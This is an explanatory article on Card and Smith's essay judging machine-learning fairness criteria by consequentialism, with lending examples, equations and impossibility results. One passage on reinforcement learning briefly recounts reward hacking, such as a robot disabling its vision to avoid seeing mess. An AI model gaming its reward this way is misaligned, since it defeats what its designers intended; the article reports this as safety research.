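# Dallas Card and Noah Smith's "On Consequentialism and Fairness" (2020)

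## The essay and the debate it entered

*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) is an essay by the computer scientists Dallas Card and Noah A. Smith about the formal definitions of fairness that researchers have written for machine learning, in which programs learn from past data to make predictions. Card and Smith judge those definitions by consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes, seen impartially, makes an action or a rule better or worse. They conclude that all the definitions have merits but that nobody has adequately justified any of them by its likely consequences, broadly considered. They also explain why consequentialism is hard to apply, and doubt that governments or companies can learn good social policy by randomising decisions.

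In 2020 Card worked in the computer science department at Stanford University. Smith held posts at the University of Washington and at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. Card conceived the scope of the essay, and both wrote it. They posted a preprint on 2 January 2020. The journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* received the manuscript on 13 January, accepted it on 17 April and published it on 8 May as a "conceptual analysis". The essay has no experiments or dataset, so its worth depends on its arguments and on how fairly it describes the research it criticises.

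Both authors work mainly on the computer analysis of language, but they had already met fairness as a practical problem. Card lists a 2019 paper with Smith and others on racial bias in hate speech detection. Card is now an assistant professor at Michigan's School of Information, according to the University of Michigan's profile *Dallas Card*. Smith remains a professor at the University of Washington in Seattle. In November 2025 he also became its first vice provost for artificial intelligence, according to the university's *Noah Smith named endowed chair and vice provost for artificial intelligence* (2025).

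### Many definitions, few reasons

By 2020 computer scientists had proposed many fairness criteria, which are formal conditions that a decision system must meet to count as fair. Demographic parity, one of the simplest, requires that each group receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Researchers then looked for algorithms that would satisfy a chosen criterion while keeping predictions accurate. Card and Smith thought this work lacked an argument for why satisfying the criterion would be the right thing to do. They wrote that most of the research had gone ahead "without any nuanced discussion of ethical foundations".

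In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) had already traced the competing definitions of fairness to older disputes about discrimination and equality, such as whether everyone should have the same chance of a benefit or whether a system should minimize harm to the worst-off. Card and Smith cite Binns in a footnote. Fazelpour and Lipton's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) appeared in the same month as Card and Smith's preprint. Fazelpour and Lipton likened the standard fairness criteria to a method in political philosophy that starts from the principles of a perfectly just world, and argued that the criteria share that method's known problems.

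Card and Smith make a narrower claim, that theirs is the first critique of these criteria made explicitly from a consequentialist perspective. The word "explicitly" matters because they acknowledge that Aziz Huq had used broadly consequentialist reasoning in 2019, when he wrote about racial bias in criminal justice. Huq wanted courts and police to evaluate such systems by their costs and benefits to minority groups.

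Later work supports the complaint but shifts its emphasis. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) finds that most proposals do draw on moral and political philosophy, but with a naïve understanding of the theories and of where they apply. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a "deluge" of definitions, each with its own assumptions, some of them unstated. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) still judges the links between group fairness measures and philosophical theories insufficient.

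### Why consequentialism

The best-known statements of consequentialism come from Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Its most familiar variety is utilitarianism, which values a state of the world by adding up everyone's well-being, but consequentialists may value outcomes in other ways. Act consequentialists judge each action by its outcomes, while rule consequentialists judge sets of rules by theirs. Card and Smith name Henry Sidgwick, Elizabeth Anscombe, Derek Parfit and Peter Singer among the philosophers who refined the idea. Anscombe is an odd inclusion, because she introduced the word "consequentialism" into philosophy in 1958 to attack the view.

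Deontological views forbid or require some actions whatever their consequences. Card and Smith's examples are religious restrictions on lending money and religious duties to give to charity. They describe such views as constraints that rule out certain options before a deontologist chooses among the rest. They report two standard objections, that deontologists cannot justify their particular constraints and that obeying the constraints will sometimes lead to a worse result. The second objection would do little to persuade a deontologist, because it comes close to restating the view.

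Social contract theorists ask which rules free and reasonable people would agree to under idealised conditions. John Rawls, the most famous recent social contract theorist, proposed imagining people who design a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing what position they will hold in it. Rawls has also influenced computer scientists, and *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* counts him among the thinkers whose work continues to motivate new fairness measures.

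Card and Smith chose consequentialism because it is influential and because it seems "at first glance" to have a natural affinity with machine learning, where a program searches for the settings that score best on a stated objective. They deny that it is necessarily superior to its rivals, and they ask other researchers to give the same extended treatment to deontology, the social contract, virtue ethics and feminist ethics.

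The denial makes their verdict conditional. Someone who thinks that a bank owes equal treatment to equal applicants, whatever the consequences, can follow the whole essay and still reject the standard it applies. But that concession may weaken the essay less than it seems to, because few ethical views give outcomes no weight. A finding that nobody has examined the outcomes of a fairness criterion should therefore trouble many people who are not consequentialists.

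### Three decisions about a loan

To show what taking consequences seriously would involve, Card and Smith describe three people who each have to decide something about lending.

In the first example, a relative asks someone for a small personal loan. The stakes seem low, and the choice looks like a simple trade-off between money and family strife. The relative might start a business that changes many lives, but the immediate effects will probably settle the matter. A consequentialist would object that there are more options than yes or no, since the same money could be invested or given to a stranger in greater need. Commonsense morality lets people favor a relative over a stranger, but an impartial judge would not. The case illustrates what philosophers call the demandingness of consequentialism, which, if followed strictly, seems to require people to give up far more for strangers than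 most think they owe.

The second person is a bank executive who must write a policy for granting loans. The policy will affect would-be borrowers, the bank's finances and its employees. Regulation limits the options, and even an impartial executive has reason to obey it, since breaking the law could have severe consequences. The executive may also want the public to see the policy as fair, but the technical literature shows that no policy can satisfy every fairness criterion researchers have proposed. Card and Smith use the case mainly to raise the question of time. A policy that is good for this year's profits may be bad for the bank's long-term success, so the executive has to decide how much weight to give later years.

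The third case is a legislator drafting a law on which lending policies banks may use. Even a selfless legislator has no agreed way to balance the interests of everyone affected, which is the problem of value. The legislator also faces the problem of uncertainty. Even if everyone agreed on the goal, the effect of any given law would be hard to forecast, because banks will respond by pursuing their own interests in whatever ways the law allows.

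Card and Smith add that each difficulty is present to some degree in all three cases. The executive also faces uncertainty, and so does the lender in the family. Card and Smith separate the cases because, they say, work on fairness in machine learning has focused primarily on the executive's position and largely ignored the broader context.

Card and Smith support this claim by reviewing the dominant criteria rather than by counting papers, and they list exceptions, including studies of feedback loops in predictive policing and of disparities in the labour market. The claim describes the criteria well. A bank executive can treat the law, the other banks and the pool of applicants as fixed and ask only whether one bank's decisions look right across groups, but a legislator has to consider how all of these might change. If every bank adopts the same criterion, that may change who applies, what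 terms are on offer and how prosperous whole neighbourhoods are. A test run on one bank's current applicants will not measure any of these changes.

### The prediction problem

The executive's problem has a standard mathematical form, and Card and Smith adopt it for the rest of their argument. It has four ingredients:

- *A*, the protected attribute, is a trait such as race, gender or age by which people should not suffer wrongful disadvantage. It divides people into two or more groups.
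- *X* is everything else the system knows about a person, such as income or credit history.
- *Ŷ* (read "Y-hat") is the system's prediction. It takes the value 1 or 0, and one of the two is better for the person concerned.
- *Y* is the true outcome, which becomes known for some people only.

For a loan, the system takes in *X*, and perhaps *A*, and predicts whether the applicant will repay. The bank approves those with *Ŷ* = 1 and later finds out who paid on time (*Y* = 1) and who did not (*Y* = 0). Card and Smith treat the system as carrying out a policy, written π, and the simplest version predicts whichever outcome is more probable for applicant *i*:

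ŷᵢ = argmax over y ∈ {0, 1} of π(Y = y | X = xᵢ, A = aᵢ)

"Argmax" picks out the value of *y* that makes the quantity after it largest. With only two values, the rule approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above one half. A real lender would usually set a higher threshold, because one default tends to cost more than one repaid loan earns. In this notation, a forecast can stand in for a decision, but "this person will probably repay" is a different claim from "this person should get the loan." A consequentialist cares about the second claim, which depends on what the loan would do for the borrower and everyone else.

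Another problem is that nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, the bank approves 600, and 540 of those repay. The bank knows that 90 per cent of its borrowers repaid, but not how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have. It may have approved anywhere from 57 per cent of the good applicants, if all 400 would have repaid, to 100 per cent, if none would have. This range may be wide for one group of applicants and narrow for another. So any criterion that refers to the true outcomes of all applicants requires information that an ordinary lender does not have. Card and Smith say that a proper check requires data in which the outcome is known independently of the system's decision, for example because someone assigned the loans at random.

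### Two legal doctrines, and why age

Two doctrines of American discrimination law inspired much of the fairness research. Disparate treatment, as Card and Smith roughly define it, means treating two people differently when they differ only in a protected attribute, as when a bank turns someone away simply for being young. Disparate impact concerns policies that look neutral but affect groups unevenly. A bank that refuses everyone without a credit history doesn't use age as a criterion, but it will refuse more young people than old, so Card and Smith suggest that the policy could hypothetically be considered discriminatory.

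Their summary leaves out part of the legal doctrine, which is that an uneven effect alone does not make a policy unlawful. The US Supreme Court's wording, quoted in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), covers practices that have a disproportionately adverse effect on minorities and are also "otherwise unjustified by a legitimate rationale". A bank could defend the credit-history rule by showing that credit history predicts repayment. Courts that apply the doctrine therefore weigh a policy's effect against the reason for it, which is closer to consequentialist thinking than simply requiring equal rates.

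The law on lending, the field from which the essay takes its examples, has changed since the essay appeared. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that writes the main rules against discrimination in lending. For decades those rules recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The CFPB removed the test in April 2026, reasoning that the lending statute lacks the language about effects on which the Supreme Court has relied in other areas. The Court has recognised disparate-impact claims in employment since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and more recently in housing. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders still may not use a neutral-looking criterion as a deliberate stand-in for a protected trait. Two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October, according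 to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

Card and Smith chose biological age as the running example of a protected attribute in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*. They explain that race and gender are complex social constructs and that reducing them to simple categories is "inherently problematic". In a footnote, they add that age is also interesting in itself because the law openly discriminates by age in some matters, such as the right to vote, and forbids such discrimination in others, such as employment.

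The essay's example of disparate treatment, that a bank may not refuse a loan simply because of age, is simpler than the actual rule. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a statistically sound credit scoring system may use an applicant's age to predict repayment, provided that age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. A 25-year-old can therefore lawfully lose points for their age.

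Age is a convenient but rather mild example. Someone still has to choose the age at which "older" begins. More importantly, people move from one group to the other as they age. A lending rule that favors older applicants may even out over a lifetime, since most people refused a loan at 25 will live to 60. A lending policy that disadvantages people by race does not even out in this way.

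## Consequentialism as a formula, and why it is hard to apply

*On Consequentialism and Fairness* sets out consequentialism in five equations, using machine learning notation. The equations describe what would seem best to someone who knew everything about the universe. Card and Smith call them "highly stylized", and then ask what a person with ordinary knowledge could do with them.

### The best action

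The starting point is act consequentialism:

(1) a* = argmax over a ∈ 𝒜 of v(cₐ)

Here 𝒜 is the set of available actions (not the protected attribute *A*), cₐ is the consequences of action *a*, and *v* is the evaluation function that assigns them a value. The best action, a*, is the one with the highest value. The consequences include everything that follows, however distant. If a loan to a relative leads to a business that employs people fifty years later, cₐ includes those jobs.

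Deontologists reject Equation 1, though it can look like a truism. Hájek raises a different objection in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, arguing that talk of an action's consequences makes no sense on one reading and, on another, rests on a startling assumption about counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened otherwise. The notation shows the difficulty, since cₐ needs a definite content even for actions that nobody takes.

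If chance plays a part in how the world unfolds, an action has many possible consequences, and Card and Smith replace the single value with an average:

(2) a* = argmax over a ∈ 𝒜 of 𝔼[v(c)], with c drawn from p(c | a)

The symbol p(c | a) is the probability that consequences *c* follow from action *a*. The expected value, 𝔼, is the sum of all possible values, each multiplied by its probability. In a constructed example, a loan has an 80 per cent chance of an outcome worth +10 and a 20 per cent chance of one worth −30. Its expected value is 8 − 6 = 2, so making the loan is better than refusing it if a refusal is worth 0. Equation 2 uses the true probabilities, not the lender's estimates.

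Equation 3 spreads the value over time:

(3) a* = argmax over a ∈ 𝒜 of Σ (t = 0 to ∞) γᵗ · 𝔼[v(sₜ₊₁)], with sₜ₊₁ drawn from p(sₜ₊₁ | a)

Time is now divided into steps, and sₜ₊₁ is the state of the whole world at step t + 1. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how quickly the weight of later steps shrinks. With γ = 0, only the first step after the action counts, and with γ = 1, every step counts equally.

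A constructed example shows how much can depend on γ. Suppose a loan is worth +10 in the first period, when the borrower has the money, and −20 in the second, when the repayments fall due. Its total value is 10 − 20γ, which is +2 at γ = 0.4 and −2 at γ = 0.6. The loan is a good idea if γ is below 0.5 and a mistake if γ is above it, even though the facts and how good or bad each period is stay the same.

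Card and Smith note that consequentialism does not require this way of splitting up the future. The sum does not include any value for the shape of a history, so at γ = 1 a life that improves has the same total as one that passes through the same levels in reverse. Setting γ = 1 also causes a technical problem that they do not mention. If the world goes on forever and stays good, the sum is infinite for every action, so equation 3 cannot rank the actions.

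### From actions to policies

Card and Smith state rule consequentialism by treating a set of rules as a policy, π, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. Most philosophers assume that a rule specifies one correct action for each situation, which is the special case where one action has probability 1.

(4) π* = argmax over π ∈ Π of 𝔼[Σ (t = 0 to ∞) γᵗ · v(sₜ₊₁)], with aₜ drawn from π(aₜ | sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ drawn from p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

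Π is the set of possible policies. At each step, the policy gives an action, and that action and the current state determine the probability of each possible next state. The best policy, π*, is the one with the highest expected total.

Philosophers have long disputed whether rule consequentialism is distinct from act consequentialism. If stealing would do more good than harm in some situation, the rule "don't steal" seems worse than "don't steal except in that situation". With enough such exceptions, the rules turn back into act consequentialism. Equation 4 is open to this objection. If there are finitely many states and actions, γ is below 1, and Π contains every possible policy, then some best policy picks the best action in each state, where "best" assumes that the policy will also govern later choices.

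One reply appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003). On the versions it favours, people should compare rules by the results of teaching them and having a society accept them. Long lists of exceptions take more effort to teach, tempt people to cheat and make it harder to trust others. Equation 4, in which a policy affects the world only through the actions it produces, has no separate term for any of these drawbacks. To include them, Card and Smith would have to limit Π to rules that people can learn, or make people's knowledge of the rules part of the state. In *Rule Consequentialism Makes Sense After All*, Cowen (2011) offers another defence, that choosing a whole bundle of choices is as legitimate as choosing a single act.

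Another objection to rule-consequentialism is that it is incoherent to aim at the best outcomes but follow a rule when breaking it would produce better ones. According to *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, this threatens only versions that rest on an overarching commitment to maximising the good. Equation 4 states such a commitment.

### Deontology as a constraint

In this notation, a deontologist's constraints are restrictions on 𝒜 or Π. A religious ban on interest, for example, removes every interest-bearing loan from 𝒜. The best option in the smaller set can never be worth more than the best option in the full set, so a constraint sometimes forces a worse choice by consequentialist standards.

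A ban on certain acts could instead be written into the formula as a large negative value in *v*, but that would change the view. *Political Philosophy and Welfare Economics* reports an argument by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that someone who treats rights violations as bad outcomes tends towards minimising their number, which is a form of consequentialism. Such a person would have to break one promise to prevent two others from being broken, but a constraint forbids breaking that promise even then. Removing options from 𝒜 represents prohibitions better than permissions. Many deontologists hold that people may favour their own children but don't have to, and removing options can't express that freedom.

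### The match with reinforcement learning

Equation 4 closely resembles the reinforcement learning problem, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. If the states and actions are finite, equation 4 is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of this task. The model consists of states, actions, transition probabilities p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), a discount factor and a reward, which here is *v*. The resemblance is only in form, because nobody gives a consequentialist *v* the way a designer gives a program its reward.

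Designers can also get the reward wrong. Card and Smith write that even in fairly controlled settings it is easy to find bad outcomes from "ill-specified value functions, improper time horizons" and computational difficulties. Their one source for this is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe an imaginary cleaning robot. If its reward covers only the task, it may knock over a vase because that is quicker, and if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may shut off its vision. They also report real cases, such as a circuit evolved to keep time that instead became a radio and picked up signals from a nearby computer.

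The citation supports the point about values well. It also supports the point about computation, because one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues list concerns goals that take too many resources to check often. The other four are side effects, rewards that a program can game, dangerous experiments during learning, and conditions that differ from those in training. None of the five is about time horizons, so the constructed loan example above illustrates that claim better.

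Card and Smith use equation 4 to identify three things reasonable people can disagree about: the value of outcomes (*v*), the likely effects of actions (*p*) and the weight of the distant future (γ). Separating these is probably the most useful thing the formula does. Two legislators who disagree about a lending law may find that they want the same results but expect banks to react differently, in which case evidence could help resolve the disagreement. But the list covers only disagreements among people who already accept the formula, and a deontologist would dispute which policies belong in Π at all.

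### Measuring and adding up well-being

Most consequentialists agree that *v* should be impartial, but many functions pass that test. The commonest choice is the utilitarian sum:

(5) v(s) = Σ (e ∈ ℰ) wₑ(s)

ℰ is the set of beings whose well-being counts, which may include animals, and wₑ(s) is the well-being of *e* in state *s*. Since each being has its own function, equation 5 can allow for differences in taste and give some kinds of being more weight than others.

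Card and Smith doubt that anyone can measure well-being in a way that allows fair comparisons between people, at least with current technology. Two borrowers may both rate their lives seven out of ten and mean different things. Measurement also depends on whether *w* stands for happiness, satisfied preferences or something else, a question Card and Smith set aside in a footnote as inessential for their purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hedonists count only pleasure and pain, while others hold that a fulfilled desire benefits a person even if they get no pleasure from it and never learn of it. Someone who badly wants a house, gets the loan and is then miserable under the repayments may be worse off on the hedonist theory but better off on the desire theory.

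Even perfect measurement would cover only the world as it is, but a consequentialist choosing between policies must estimate *w* for worlds that do not exist. Nobody knows how detailed a model this would take. Card and Smith conclude that valuing a single state may be infeasible, let alone a sequence of them. This may be too pessimistic, since comparing two policies requires valuing only the differences between their results.

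Aggregation, or combining many people's well-being into one number, causes more trouble. Card and Smith object that a sum ignores how well-being is distributed, so an equal society and an unequal one can score the same. In a constructed example, two groups of ten people have the same total wealth, 100. In one group, everyone has 10. In the other, one person has 91 and the other nine have 1 each. In a footnote, Card and Smith suggest making well-being a function that rises more and more slowly with wealth, such as the logarithm. The equal group then scores much higher, at 10 × ln 10, or about 23.0, compared with ln 91 + 9 × ln 1, or about 4.5, for the unequal group.

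The logarithm deals with unequal wealth, but Card and Smith's objection was about unequal well-being. If the numbers 10, 91 and 1 already measure well-being, the footnote's logarithm does not apply and the sums are again equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these issues and illustrates the second with 10,000 badly-off people and 100,000 better-off ones. If the badly-off have 1 unit of well-being each and the others 10, the total is 1,010,000. If they have 8 and 9, the total is only 980,000, yet many people would prefer this distribution. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to gains for the worse off, can explain why. If the badly-off group's well-being counts five times as much, the first total becomes 1,050,000 and the second 1,300,000.

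Any particular prioritarian weighting looks arbitrary, and unequal weights may violate impartiality. But prioritarianism does show that Card and Smith overstate their case when they write that "any function" from many people's welfare to one number will fail to distinguish dramatically different distributions. Any continuous function of this kind will give some different distributions the same score, but it can still be sensitive to inequality. They are right that most solutions spoil the simplicity of the utilitarian ideal.

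### Paternalism and politics

Some critics, including feminist philosophers, reject the ideal of impartiality itself. They find it subtly paternalistic, and say it values individual autonomy over relationships and care while ignoring who already holds power. Card and Smith largely concede the point, noting that otherwise enlightened philosophers presumed to know what was best for others, failed to see the harms of colonialism, and believed that some classes of people did not count or were not fully rational.

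Card and Smith argue that no choice of *v* is neutral. Every action distributes benefits and harms unevenly, and even one that makes everybody better off will help some people more than others. In the example of the two groups, someone who uses the plain sum of wealth is indifferent between the groups, while someone who uses the logarithm favors the nine poor people over the rich one. Neither choice follows from the facts, so they hold that advocating one notion of value as correct is "fundamentally a political act".

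They still think that an acceptable *v* might have to meet some conditions, such as being disinterested and not self-defeating. But their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the equations, which they introduced as statements of what is objectively best. If no evaluation function is acceptable to everyone, equation 1 is a template for many rival theories, one for each *v*. Disagreement alone does not prove that no *v* is correct, and many utilitarians would say that equation 5 is. But Card and Smith do establish that nobody can put a *v* into a lending law without taking a side in this disagreement.

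### How much the future counts

On discounting, Card and Smith cite *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), in which the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit ask readers to imagine learning at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. Any steady discount would justify such a trade if the gap in time were long enough. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per year, one life today outweighs a million lives about 1,375 years from now.

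Economists have good reason to discount future money, since money invested today will grow, but this does not justify discounting future well-being. As Cowen explains in *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007), a discount rate of zero means that the future counts as much as the present, which is γ = 1 in equation 3. In *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta*, Mogensen reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that nobody should discount well-being merely because it comes later, but suspects that this agreement neglects agent-relative reasons. These reasons depend on who is acting, as when a parent has special reason to help their own child, so an impartial consequentialist cannot appeal to them.

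Card and Smith also lean towards γ = 1, but they say that discounting is hard to avoid in practice because predictions get worse further into the future. The number of possible futures grows exponentially, so just two possibilities at each step produce over a billion histories after 30 steps. In chaotic systems, tiny errors about the present also grow into large errors later. These are good reasons to be modest about *p*, but not to lower γ. A consequentialist who cannot foresee the effects of a law in 2100 should spread probability widely over the possible outcomes, which is different from caring less about the people alive then.

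Card and Smith add that people today arguably have an even greater responsibility to think about future generations than about the present one, because the unborn cannot argue for their own interests. This follows from the claim that valuation is political, since the unborn have no part in the politics. The argument is for giving future generations more thought, not more weight, because γ cannot exceed 1 in equation 3.

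### Not knowing how much one knows

People also do not know how good their own predictions are. Card and Smith call this uncertainty about our uncertainty. A bank may think that a borrower has a 90 per cent chance of repaying without knowing how much to trust that figure.

One common response is to judge people by what they had reason to believe would turn out best. Card and Smith object that this ignores the time and effort needed to work out the best action, and that it seems to excuse people who have a poor picture of the world. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the probabilities people assign to outcomes must be rational or justified, and suggests tying them to the evidence available at the time. A lender who ignored published default rates would then have no excuse.

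Rules seem to reduce the work of deciding how to act, because someone who follows a policy only has to recognise the situation and do what the policy prescribes. Card and Smith compare this, half-jokingly, to a neural network that takes the same time to compute an answer in every case. They say that following rules is arguably a philosophical solution, but admit that somebody still has to discover the best policy.

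Rule consequentialism moves the problem to the choice of rules, where it is in some ways easier. A legislature has more time and information than a loan officer. A rule also applies to many cases, which supply evidence about how it works, and people can plan around it. Cowen (2006) argues in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* that stable rules limit the damage one person can do, and so make the future somewhat more predictable, but do not remove the problem. Nobody can say with confidence whether the United States would be more stable with its present constitution or with proportional representation. A mistaken rule also does harm in every case it covers.

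### The argument from unpredictable consequences

The philosopher James Lenman drew a more radical conclusion in 2000, that consequentialism is not an adequate ethical theory. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum named after Lenman's article, sets out the reasoning. An adequate ethical theory must guide people, but nobody has any idea what the long-term effects of their actions will be, so nobody has any idea what consequentialism tells them to do. Even trivial acts seem to have long-term effects that nobody can predict. Cowen points out that a driver who stops at a yellow light delays other drivers, which alters the timing of later conceptions and so changes who will be born, perhaps including a future Hitler.

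Lenman imagines planners who must choose between two beaches for the D-Day landings. One beach is probably much better, but they have no idea which, and a landing on beach A will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks the dog gives them at best an extremely weak reason to prefer beach B. Cowen replaces the dog with a hundred civilians and says that the planners should obviously spare them. He argues that only large changes overturn rough comparisons. One new piano piece by Beethoven would not change the mind of someone who ranks him and Mozart as roughly equal, but fifty new symphonies as good as the Fifth would.

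Cowen also supposes that the planners know beach A would be better in a windstorm, that a windstorm is very unlikely, and that they know of nothing else favouring either beach. They should then choose A. Cowen concludes that Lenman's argument requires complete ignorance about the main thing at stake, and that such ignorance is rare. He also concludes that uncertainty supports "big event consequentialism", in which large goods and evils deserve extra attention.

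The windstorm example is the stronger part of the reply, because it shows how little information a consequentialist needs to have some reason to act. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, since we can know which choice of beach is more likely to win the war and still know little about who will be born a century later. The argument from large benefits is also incomplete. If the future of civilisation is at stake, a hundred lives are small by comparison too, and Cowen gives no measure by which the uncertainty makes the dog negligible but not the civilians. A deontologist would also spare the civilians, so the intuition that we should spare them is not evidence for consequentialism in particular.

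A simpler defence is that if nothing suggests the unknown effects favour either beach, they add the same amount to both expected values in equation 2. The visible difference then decides the choice, even if it is only a dog's leg. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* likewise holds that high unseen stakes do not overturn ordinary judgements about expected value. This defence works for anyone willing to assign probabilities to the distant future, but not for someone who thinks we know too little to do so. Together, the replies defeat the claim that consequences cannot guide anyone, but they do not show that consequentialism gives reliable guidance on close questions.

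Many questions about lending are close calls. Card and Smith respond to the worry about uncertainty by saying that people are not totally ignorant and that trying to help others is likely to do more good than trying to harm them. That is true, but a legislator usually has to choose between two laws that are both meant to help. Cowen's advice to be firm about large goals and tentative about the means is more useful for such choices. He compares a political view to a bet on a slightly crooked roulette wheel, where even the best number will usually lose.

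### Demandingness

The last group of objections comes from thought experiments. If a surgeon could save five patients by killing one, simply adding up the immediate effects would favour the killing. Card and Smith reply that many such conflicts disappear once all the consequences are counted, and they think it is obvious why nobody would want a policy of killing patients. They do not state the reason, but presumably people would stop trusting hospitals.

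Card and Smith give more weight to the objection that consequentialism demands too much. Another constructed example, which also treats well-being as the logarithm of wealth, illustrates the problem. One person has wealth of 100 and another has 1. If the richer person gives away one unit, their well-being falls by about 0.01 and the poorer person's rises by about 0.69. Further transfers keep raising the total until each has 50.5. The assumption that makes equation 5 favour equality therefore also requires the richer person to give away almost half their wealth, and it would require much more if the example included more poor people.

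Card and Smith answer that people who ruin themselves can do less good over the long term than those who make smaller sacrifices they can keep up. This lowers the demand, but the largest sacrifice a person can sustain for life is still very large. They accept that the best action may conflict with moral intuition. Rule consequentialists have another reply, which the essay does not use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bringing children up to care as much about every stranger as about themselves would take enormous effort, so the best rules to teach would require less sacrifice and would let people give special attention to family and friends.

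## The case against the standard fairness criteria

Nobody can compute the best policy in equation 4, but it still provides a standard for judging simpler rules. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* applies that standard to six fairness criteria that were prominent in machine learning research by 2020. Card and Smith separate the three that an auditor can check by examining the policy itself from the three that require a dataset of actual cases.

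### The six criteria

The first three restrict how a policy may work, whatever its results:

- Unawareness forbids any use of the protected attribute: π(y | x, A = 0) = π(y | x, A = 1) for every *x* (equation 7). Two applicants with the same income and credit history get the same answer whether they are 25 or 60. Most researchers consider this unhelpful, because other features often reveal the attribute. A long credit history, for example, is a good clue to age.
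- Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar predictions for people with similar features. They suggested that public deliberation should settle who counts as similar, and the effects depend heavily on that choice.
- A lottery gives no chance to people who fail some minimum requirement and an equal chance to everyone else. The US Diversity Visa programme works this way.

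The other three compare results across groups. Below, *P* is a share of the people in the dataset, p̂ is the predicted probability of repayment, and *A* is 0 for older applicants and 1 for younger ones.

- Demographic parity requires equal approval rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) (equation 8).
- Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among those who would repay: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) (equation 9). Equality of odds adds the same condition for those who would default.
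- Equal calibration requires that, among people with similar predicted probabilities, the same share of each group repays: P(Y = 1 | b ≤ p̂ < c, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | b ≤ p̂ < c, A = 1) for every interval from *b* to *c* (equation 10).

Equation 8 measures only how many loans are granted, not whether they are repaid, so "outcome" is a loose term for what it covers. Equation 10 is also looser than the usual meaning of calibration. If the system gives some applicants a 70 to 80 per cent chance of repaying, and 60 per cent of them repay in each group, the equation holds even though the predictions are too high for both groups.

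### Why a bank cannot satisfy them all

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) derived a formula that ties the different kinds of error together. In lending terms, let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, PPV the share of approved applicants who repay, FNR the share of good applicants whom the bank refuses, and FPR the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. Then

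FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their FPRs must differ. In a constructed example, 80 of 100 older applicants would repay a loan, as would 50 of 100 younger ones. In each group, the bank approves 90 per cent of those who would repay, and 90 per cent of those it approves repay. It therefore approves 72 older applicants who would repay and 8 who would default, and 45 younger applicants who would repay and 5 who would default. The bank violates equality of odds because it approves 40 per cent of the older defaulters but only 10 per cent of the younger ones.

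Chouldechova was explaining a controversy over COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Among those who did not reoffend, the score had classed 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as high-risk. Yet a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups.

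Chouldechova is too quick to say that equal calibration guarantees equal PPV once someone divides the scores into high and low. This need not hold if one group's members cluster just above the dividing line. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, do not rely on this claim. They require calibration in the strict sense, and that people with the same true outcome have the same average score in both groups. They prove that a scoring system can meet these conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and that the same limit applies to approximate versions of the conditions.

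Both results take the base rates as fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) instead model people who choose whether to comply with a requirement, such as a tax rule, by weighing the burden of complying against a better chance of a favourable decision. An authority first equalises the error rates, partly by randomising decisions. It then adjusts what a favourable decision is worth in each group until both comply at the same rate, and the conflict disappears. But if complying is more burdensome across the board for one group, the same decision has to be worth more to its members. A lender who copied the scheme might have to offer approved younger borrowers better terms than approved older ones, which many people would call unfair in its own right.

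So a bank has to choose among the criteria, and nothing in the criteria favors one over another. Card and Smith want the bank to base its choice on consequences.

### Rules without a check on their effects

Card and Smith first criticize unawareness, individual fairness and lotteries. Each rules out certain policies in advance, and none includes a way to check the results after a bank adopts it. Card and Smith say these criteria have "more of a deontological flavor", since they start from the idea that similar people should get similar treatment or that everyone deserves an equal chance. The people who proposed them may have expected good results, but Card and Smith think it far from obvious that these rules produce the best ones.

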